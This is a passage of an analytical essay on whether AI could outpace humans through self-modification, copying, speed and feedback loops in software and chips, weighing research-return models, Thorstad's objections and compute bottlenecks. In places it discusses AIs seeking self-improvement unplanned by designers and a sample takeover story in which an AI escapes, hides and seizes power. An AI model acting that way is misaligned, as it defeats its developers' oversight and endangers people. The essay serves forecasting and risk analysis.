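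An AI might try to improve itself even if its designers did not plan for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the argument that greater ability is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that understood this would have a reason to try to become more capable.

### Minds that may be too tangled to edit

To improve itself by design, an AI must know which changes make sense. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, treat this as the one absolute requirement for an intelligence explosion. An AI that could do any household job would not be enough. The explosion would begin when an AGI was good enough to work in an AGI research laboratory. They consider it almost true by definition that a proper AGI would meet the requirement, because it would have every human intellectual ability and some humans would understand its design.

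But a mind may be hard for anyone to understand. Sotala reports that Loosemore argued in 2007 that a mind's overall behaviour might not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its parts. An engineer could then know how every part worked and still not know which one to change. A related question is whether intelligence has a compact theory or is a set of special tricks, which Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár called the "intelligibility of intelligence" in 2010.

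A mind that did not understand itself could still systematically try out designs related to its own. This is closer to how developers improve AI now. A language model gets its skills from training, which sets billions of parameters, and neither the developers nor the model can identify what most of them do. But the developers understand the training program, and they can vary it and keep whatever works.

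AI models already help develop AI, for example by writing code and analysing research papers (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*). A model that does such work usually improves its successor rather than itself, since its own parameters stay the same while the developer trains a new model. The successor might not share its goals, and nobody can yet prove much about the goals of a network with billions of parameters. Sotala's first precaution is therefore unavailable for now, which leaves testing.

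### When each doubling comes sooner

The law of motion used earlier for copied workers also describes this loop. If A is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that developers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

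Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then changes in proportion to

A^(λ − β).

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with β = 0.5, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

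| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | The same | 1.11 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |

In the first case, the equation allows infinitely many doublings within 15 years, though some physical limit would intervene first, as with the speed explosion. But progress can be slow for a long time even when λ/β is above 1. Ten doublings take 7.5 years in the first case, much longer than the days or weeks of a hard takeoff. They would take less time if the first doubling were quicker.

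### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom describes the same loop in other terms. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the fourth chapter of his book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress. Bostrom expects optimisation power to grow rapidly after "crossover", the point where most of the effort comes from the AI itself.

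Crossover may be a long way off even for a useful tool. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, this saves them 0.05% of their working time, so the company makes its next improvement very slightly sooner.

In the law of motion, L^λ corresponds to optimisation power and A^(β − 1)/c to recalcitrance. Bostrom's most dramatic example assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. This is equivalent to setting β to zero, so that a given percentage improvement never becomes harder.

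The example has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and becoming infinite after 18. These figures follow if people alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months, and the AI adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, starting with as much as the people supply. If I is intelligence, which starts at 1, and t is time in months, then

dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × (1 + I) × I.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect that AI would be easy to improve around the human level (he calls this low recalcitrance). For example, an AI might quickly read the whole internet, or its owners might buy it much more hardware. A participant in the guide's discussion replied that developers would probably have already used these improvements to reach the human level. Language models are evidence for this, because they learned from much of the internet while still far below people at many tasks.

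### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that such growth assumptions are far too strong. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would then quickly make it hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that growth would probably slow for several reasons.

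Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder regardless of who works on them.

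The loop can continue even if research productivity falls. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times (an eighteenfold increase). In the law of motion, λ/β was therefore about 5, even though each improvement was much harder than the last. Chips could not do research, so no loop resulted. For AI, whether the loop continues depends heavily on how much research labour each software improvement adds.

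Thorstad's second reason is that one slow step can hold up everything else, as Amdahl's law implies. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that some experiments only look unavoidably slow. Researchers might wait for a silicon crystal to grow because they haven't thought of a quicker experiment that would answer the same question. A more intelligent AI might think of one, but nobody can say in advance how often this would work.

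The third reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips that pack in more of them need more energy and can overheat. These limits matter less when AI improves its own software, which can run on existing chips. But software can have limits too, as sorting algorithms do, and developers may already be close to some of them.

Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasts and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially.

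METR has since published one, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. According to Tadepalli, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every four to seven months. This partly answers the challenge, although task length is not the same as intelligence, and the computing power used for training also grew exponentially. In any case, the loop does not require each AI to be much more intelligent than the last if more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

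Thorstad also criticises a premise of Chalmers's argument, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

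These are good reasons to doubt a rapid thousandfold rise in intelligence, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI could achieve something less, such as outpacing one laboratory. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Much of his criticism also doesn't apply to a slow rise. Loosemore and Goertzel would call it an explosion "of sorts" even if AI took a century to become 1,000 times as capable as people.

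### Estimates close to the dividing line

Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that research effort grows at about the same rate, which gives a λ/β ratio of 1. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With β at 0.5, a ratio of 1.07 would make each doubling only about 2% shorter than the last, so progress would be close to ordinary exponential growth.

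The estimates are uncertain largely because researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli ran many simulations with different values for each input. Of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest.

Tadepalli also doubts that the usual equation describes research correctly, because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from progress in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do.

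If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest, then even unlimited AI labour can make research at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times

as productive as people working alone. Here σ measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks makes research at most six times as productive. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

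A lasting acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the necessary level of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so the true chance of a lasting acceleration is lower if such a shortage would slow research.

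### Computing power for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power in AI research. They write research effort as

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × H^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where K is computing power for research, H is research labour and γ is the weight given to computing power. In this equation, σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows what would happen if research labour increased a hundredfold while computing power stayed the same, with equal weights for the two. The last column gives the condition for AI progress to accelerate.

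| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | λ greater than β |
| 1 | 10 times as much | λ/2 greater than β |
| 0.5 | Just under twice as much | β below zero |
| 0 | No more than before | β below zero |

If β were below zero, each discovery would make the next one easier, and research by people alone would accelerate. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in practice the loop can accelerate only if σ is at least 1.

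The table's value of 2.58 for σ was estimated from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During those years, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

The result changed completely when they accounted for the growing size of AI models. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so progress may depend on how many such tests a company can afford. Large training runs have become more expensive even though each calculation costs less. Counting these large experiments instead of raw computing power gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing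 without more experiments.

The evidence does not settle which version is right, since it consists of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the level that acceleration requires, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

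Whitfill and Wu point out that small experiments might replace large ones. If researchers can predict a result from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 such tests with the compute needed for one full-sized run. But this is a one-time gain, so AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests for progress to keep accelerating.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic. They consider two possible bottlenecks, expensive experiments and the months it takes to train a new model, and find possible ways around both. Better algorithms reduce the cost of experiments, training runs and running AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, a three-month training run might take six weeks. This helps less if developers use the savings to train more capable models, because full-sized experiments then become larger too. The finding that some algorithms show their benefits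 only at large scale is another reason to take the experiment bottleneck seriously.

### What AI contributes to AI research

AI systems have already found ways to improve AI. AlphaEvolve, an agent Google DeepMind built on top of language models, discovered algorithms that reduced the training time of a language model by 1%, according to the company. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that reduction equals about three days of progress.

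Cunningham and colleagues collected more recent figures, most of them also self-reported:

- In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic reported a gain of about four times with its model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, reported that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
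- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much AI research has sped up. An engineer can produce more code without making more discoveries, and people may misjudge their own productivity. In tests, models generally do better than people given eight to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but the models often fail at complex debugging.

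Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to test roughly whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With λ/β at 1, research effort would also have to double to keep progress at the same rate, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. They estimate the gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5.

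On these figures, AI speeds up AI research, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is fragile because it relies on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers.

Any acceleration might be temporary. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, perfecting it can only double its speed. Amdahl's law also applies, so once AI has made the easy parts of training efficient, further progress depends on the parts it cannot improve.

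Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might be narrow. AI could surpass people at improving algorithms, and perhaps in similar fields such as mathematics, without surpassing them at other work, for example because it lacked the data to learn that work.

### One AI working on itself

Most of these calculations assume that better software provides more AI researchers, so they combine self-modification with copying. To see what self-modification does alone, imagine one AI that is as capable as a single good AI researcher, thinks at human speed and makes no copies. Suppose 4,000 human researchers with the same computers would triple the efficiency of AI software each year. The lone AI would need 63 years to achieve the same improvement if λ = 0.5, and about five years if λ = 0.2.

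It would then have to become a much better researcher. To match a laboratory of 1,000 scientists, it would again need 32 times one person's output at λ = 0.5, or four times at λ = 0.2. If each doubling of software efficiency made its research 1.5 times as productive, as in the rough estimate for today's engineers, its software would have to become about 370 times as efficient in the first case and 11 times in the second. Even if progress did not slow down, that improvement would take about 340 years in the first case and 11 years in the second.

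A low λ therefore helps a lone AI compete with a large group, but it also makes acceleration less likely. At λ = 0.2, progress speeds up only if β is below 0.2.

The lone AI could avoid this slow start if it found one very large improvement. Bostrom thinks a single insight into software might produce superintelligence. Thorstad agrees that this is possible but objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

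## Whether the channels are separate, and what they yield together

Sotala wrote in 2016 that each channel "could be sufficient by itself", meaning that one would be enough if it worked. The probability that at least one will work depends on whether the channels are independent. Two channels are independent if learning whether one is enough would not change the odds that the other is.

### The chance that at least one is enough

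Suppose there are five channels and each has a 20% chance of taking AI past some threshold. These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such chances. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 67%.

If they all stand or fall together, the chance is 20%, however many channels there are.

A more realistic case lies between the two. Suppose all five channels need one condition, such as a plentiful supply of chips, and this condition has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each channel has a 40% chance of being enough. Any one channel then still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is enough is

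0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 46%.

The three cases also differ in how much a critic achieves by ruling out a channel.

| | Independent | One shared condition | Stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of the five is enough | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| The same chance after one has failed | 59% | 33% | 0% |
| The same chance after four have failed | 20% | 5% | 0% |

If the channels share a condition, each failure is evidence that the condition doesn't hold, so after four failures the fifth channel is unlikely to work. This assumes that nobody knows why the channels failed. If a speed explosion turns out to be impossible only because chip factories take years to build, that is little evidence against copying an AI onto chips that already exist.

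### Hardware and modifiable minds

The channels overlap because several of them benefit from both conditions in Sotala's 2012 survey, growing hardware and minds that are easy to modify. According to Sotala, greater processing power comes entirely from hardware, and better hardware also greatly strengthens copying, communication, the design of new mental modules and the removal of biases. Easily modified minds also help with communication, new modules and removing biases, as well as with perfect co-operation, the transfer of skills and the use of parallel processors. The first three would therefore be weaker if either condition failed.

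The table applies his two conditions to the seven channels and adds the bottlenecks that several of them share.

| Channel | More or better hardware | Minds that are easy to modify | Main bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Essential, but already built | Not needed once an efficient program exists | Chips and energy |
| Copying | Essential | Not needed | Chips and energy |
| Coordination | Helpful | Important, though less so for identical copies | Chips to run the group |
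| Speed | Essential | Needed mainly to use parallel processors | Chip factories and physical experiments |
| Better algorithms | Needed to test ideas | Important | Chips for experiments |
| Thinking better than people | Helpful | Important | Physical experiments |
| Self-modification | Needed for tests and training | Essential | Chips for experiments and training |

The two conditions, which Sotala treats as separate, overlap for current AI because developers modify a language model mainly by training it. Training takes chips and electricity, so a shortage of either would also slow the channels that seem to depend only on modifiable minds. On this evidence, the channels are closer to the case with one shared condition than to the independent case.

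Physical limits are unlikely to stop hardware growth soon. Sotala cites Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If a mind needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, that computer could run 10²⁶ such minds. Sotala concludes that even if hardware stalled while digital minds were roughly equal to people, a later breakthrough might upset the balance.

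Money, electricity and factories set much nearer limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power, probably within a decade. Limited chip production, a shortage of data or communication delays between chips could also stop this growth. These limits would affect several channels at once, because the same chips train new models, run copies and test new algorithms.

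Physical experiments are a different kind of bottleneck. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up drug development much less than mathematics, so an AI with several advantages over people could still have to wait for the same clinical trials as they do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) compares this with Liebig's law of the minimum, which holds that growth depends on the scarcest resource rather than the total. A plant that lacks nitrogen doesn't grow faster when it gets more water. The essay also quotes a 2017 argument by Chollet that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will become bottlenecks. But a bottleneck need not be permanent. A scarce input becomes more valuable, so AIs and their owners would have a strong reason to increase its supply.

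### Detailed stories and long lists

Few people calculate these probabilities. Most judge how convincing the scenarios sound, which can mislead them in two opposite ways.

One error is to judge a scenario more likely because it is more detailed. Two events together can't be more likely than either of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this perhaps the simplest law of probability, but people often break it. In one experiment, a group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher estimates.

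Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the possibility that people took the shorter statement to mean that relations would break down without an invasion, because each group saw only one statement. He concludes that extra details can make a forecast seem more plausible while making it less probable, and warns readers to count the details in futurists' predictions.

A story in which an AI improves itself, escapes, hides, gains money and takes over the world has five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance. A vivid story may still persuade people more than the statement that AI could somehow become too powerful. Considering several routes instead of a single story avoids this error.

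Sceptics can make the same mistake. Anyone who expects AI to stay near human level must expect every channel to fail, which is also a conjunction. If five independent channels each have an 80% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is again 33%.

The opposite error comes from making a list. Tversky and Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a possibility by naming specific ways it could happen usually makes people think it more likely, while unpacking the alternatives makes them think it less likely.

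Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two illnesses and for "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The others saw a list with three more illnesses on it. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The longer list also cut the average probability for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31% to 16%.

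This experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since the longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues shows a clear error. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had suffered a heart attack, and each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
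|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. When there were only two possibilities, survival or death in hospital, medical students' average estimates did add up to 99%. People therefore seem to overestimate named possibilities at the expense of unnamed ones.

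A list of routes by which AI could outpace people might have the same effect. A reader who considers one route at a time may give each too much weight, because the alternative is the vague possibility that nothing much happens. The number of routes also depends on how an author divides them. Splitting one of the five channels in two and giving each half 20% raises the combined probability, assuming independence, from 67% to 74%, though nothing about AI has changed. Sotala has used several different divisions.

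Unpacking can also lower the probability people give, as it did in some later experiments when the listed examples were unusual. A list that includes merging minds and superorganisms might therefore make the whole argument seem less likely than it is.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, this means also listing ways progress could stall, such as chip shortages, expensive electricity, slow experiments, regulation, war or a loss of investor interest. Several of these would block more than one channel, so a reader would have to consider what the channels have in common.

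### Danaher's "decisive advantage thesis"

In a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher examines what Sotala's catalogue could prove. He uses the name "decisive advantage thesis" for the claim that future AIs would have significant and possibly decisive advantages over people, and shows that two larger arguments depend on it.

The first is I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore design still better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. Danaher points out that this assumes the machine has a decisive advantage in every ability needed to design AI. An AI that beat people at most things but lacked one of these abilities might not start this cycle of improvement.

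The other is an argument for doom. If something vastly more powerful than people has goals that conflict with theirs, doom is likely to follow. Any AI that surpasses people is likely to be vastly more powerful, and likely to have conflicting goals, so doom is likely if such an AI exists. The decisive advantage thesis supports the premise about power. Without it, a hostile AI would be no more worrying than a hostile person.

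Danaher finds that Sotala's advantages together make a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but are "not quite enough in themselves" to establish either the argument for doom or the argument for an intelligence explosion. Those arguments also need advantages of the right kind. Co-operation seems to him to help the first and self-improvement the second, but both connections need more work. He thinks the argument for doom is stronger.

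He also doubts that AIs would co-operate perfectly. Even ants in a colony don't, and self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine, in which case AIs would keep some of it.

Danaher's point about the right kind of advantage complicates any calculation of the chance that at least one channel is enough, because the calculation makes sense only if every channel has to pass the same threshold. Copying might let AI take over most accounting work, and better algorithms might let it surpass mathematicians. Combining these chances would give the probability that AI surpasses some people at some task, which is far higher than the probability that it surpasses a research laboratory or humanity as a whole.

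### Channels that multiply one another

Channels can also succeed together when none would be enough alone. Suppose 100 AIs each think five times as fast as a person. At λ = 0.5, 100 workers do ten times as much research as one, so if the gains multiply, the AIs do 50 times as much as one person. That is more than a laboratory of 1,000 scientists, which does about 32 times as much at the same λ. Neither one fast AI nor 100 AIs at human speed would outpace the laboratory.

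The gain shrinks quickly if part of the work stays as slow as before. If a tenth of the work gets no faster, Amdahl's law gives a total gain of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5.

The table shows how different combinations fare.

| Advantage | Gain if all the work gets faster | Gain if a tenth of it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| Copies alone | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| Speed and copies | 50 times | 8.5 times |
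| Speed, copies and a further doubling of output | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| Speed, copies and half as much of the slow work | Does not apply | 14.7 times |

Once an AI has most of the gains that speed and copies can provide, doubling either again adds very little, and halving the slow tenth of the work adds much more. If that tenth consists of experiments, an AI could halve it by choosing them better, so better judgement may be worth most when an AI already has plenty of speed and copies.

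The same bottleneck affects human organisations, so it can make AI's lead hardly noticeable without eliminating it. If a tenth of the laboratory's work also takes a fixed time, its 1,000 scientists do only 7.8 times as much as one person. The AIs are still ahead, but by 9% instead of 58%.

Speed and copying also use the same chips. At recent prices, running one copy of a model at 2.5 times normal speed cost as much as running five copies at normal speed. A group of copies that was both large and fast would need far more computing power than one that was only large or only fast, so multiplying the two gains is correct only if the owner can afford both.

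In a larger example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a human-level AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. If research output scaled in proportion to speed, the AI could do the work of 10,000 engineers. By then there would probably be far more than 10,000 human AI developers, so speed alone would not put it ahead of them. But with enough hardware, it could copy itself until its total thinking time far exceeded theirs. The Center considers speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to people, although it accepts Hanson's point that they might give a single boost rather than lasting growth.

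It adds that other wealthy groups not far behind could use the same advantages. This is a good argument against one AI suddenly outgrowing all the others, but a much weaker argument that people would keep up, since the competitors would also be using AI.

Proving that no single channel is enough for AI to outpace people would not prove that AI will stay near human level, because several channels together might be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models both simplify reality. A disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds alone. Similarly, AI might outpace people through speed and copying together, or through one very good algorithm.

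### Three loops that could run in turn

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) is a newer version of the argument that there are several routes. It describes three feedback loops through which AI improves AI. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better equipment for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

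The table gives estimates from Davidson and colleagues, who call the numbers very rough. "Acceleration" means that each advance in capability takes less time than the last. The room for improvement is how much each loop could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
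|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵, or 10¹⁴ with all the energy of the sun |

The estimates of acceleration depend on the ratio λ/β, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, past data on computing power per dollar suggest about 5, but this counts spending on equipment as well as cognitive work, so the ratio would be lower for a feedback loop in which AI added only cognitive work.

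The argument about chip production is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots and factories they can build, and any improvement in the robots makes output more than double. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation and conflict, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower than the table's estimates.

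Each loop could in principle run without the other two. Better software can run on existing chips, better chips can run existing software, and robots can build more factories of a known design. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can themselves generate the data needed to automate it. Chip design would follow more slowly, since much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices and the tests are physical. Robots would have to improve greatly before they could run the whole supply chain.

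They therefore expect three kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion adds better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops. If software improvements run out, the chip loops could still start later and revive them, because new hardware makes new software methods practical. This is a strong reply to critics who think a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from improving its own software. The shortage would delay an explosion, but the chip loops would gradually relieve the shortage.

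The estimates also show how independent Davidson and colleagues think the loops are. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration alone would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.35) = 82.5%.

But they put the chance that the two loops can do so together at only 75%. That figure includes every case in which one loop is enough alone, plus any in which the two succeed only in combination, so the chance that at least one is enough alone must lie between 65% and 75%. For all three loops, independence would give 96.5%, but their estimate is 90%. They evidently expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent, although the estimates are too rough to measure how much.

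How much software can improve is the least certain part. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10⁵-fold improvement, and they guess that another 10⁷-fold might be possible beyond that, for a total of 10¹². If recent trends continue, every 1,000-fold increase in effective computing power produces an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software alone could therefore produce four such advances, but an overestimate of a few powers of ten would remove one or two of them.

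Delays make the fastest traditional scenarios look unlikely. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely now, because training a new model takes about three months. They find three slower scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, only all three loops together can make progress accelerate. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
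- In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but slows after a gain of about 1,000 times. Growth resumes later as AI improves chips and builds factories.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

In the bumpy scenario, people might see the software loop slow down and wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. In the gradual one, the need to build mines, factories and power stations would give them years of warning.

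80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's separate estimate for software, which is more modest than the physical limits suggest. He thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one year was possible.

Each loop would also give power to different groups. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States. Improving chips would require help from countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Building factories on a huge scale could favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and might impose fewer legal obstacles.

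### Which channels drive progress now

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools or reason at length, contribute another factor of three a year. Together, these three trends have the same effect as increasing training computation about 40-fold a year.

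On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about 40% of this and the two kinds of software progress for about 30% each. Epoch AI's figures give almost the same split. It estimates that training computation grows about fivefold a year, and its best guess for all software progress is about tenfold a year, so software's share is 59%. But its range for software runs from twofold to 50-fold, so the share could be between 30% and 71%.

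Cunningham and colleagues give 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the gain from doubling software efficiency. If doubling training computation adds the same amount, fivefold annual growth in hardware adds about 10 points a year. Software adds about 7 points a year if its efficiency improves threefold annually, and about 15 if it improves tenfold.

Software may have contributed a larger share of AI progress since 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models, and capabilities rose in a recent year when training computation grew little. But researchers also use a great deal of computing power to test ideas, in addition to what they use to train the final model, so some of the progress that looks like better software depended on having more hardware.

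Gains cannot always be divided into a share from algorithms and a share from hardware, because some methods, such as the Transformer, seem to give their full benefit only on large computers, so the gain depends on both together.

Capability scores reflect almost nothing about copying or speed, because a test gives one model a set of questions and usually ignores how many copies could answer at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates growth in the number of copies separately. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given quality falls about tenfold. The number of AIs of that quality could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

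The tenfold figure relies partly on prices. In late 2022, a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and less than three years later a better one cost about $0.04. But competition and cheaper chips can also lower prices, and neither lets an existing chip run more copies. MIRI cites work that attributes only about a threefold yearly fall in prices to algorithms, which would make the number of AIs grow 7.5-fold a year. Research also speeds up by less than the number of AIs grows. At λ = 0.5, a 25-fold increase in AIs makes their research five times as fast, and at λ = 0.2 less than twice as fast.

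There is much less evidence that coordination or self-modification has driven recent progress. Teams of agents have had mixed results, and by Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimates, AI's help with AI research isn't yet enough on its own to keep progress accelerating. Most of the measured gains still come from companies buying more hardware and employing people to find better ways to use it.

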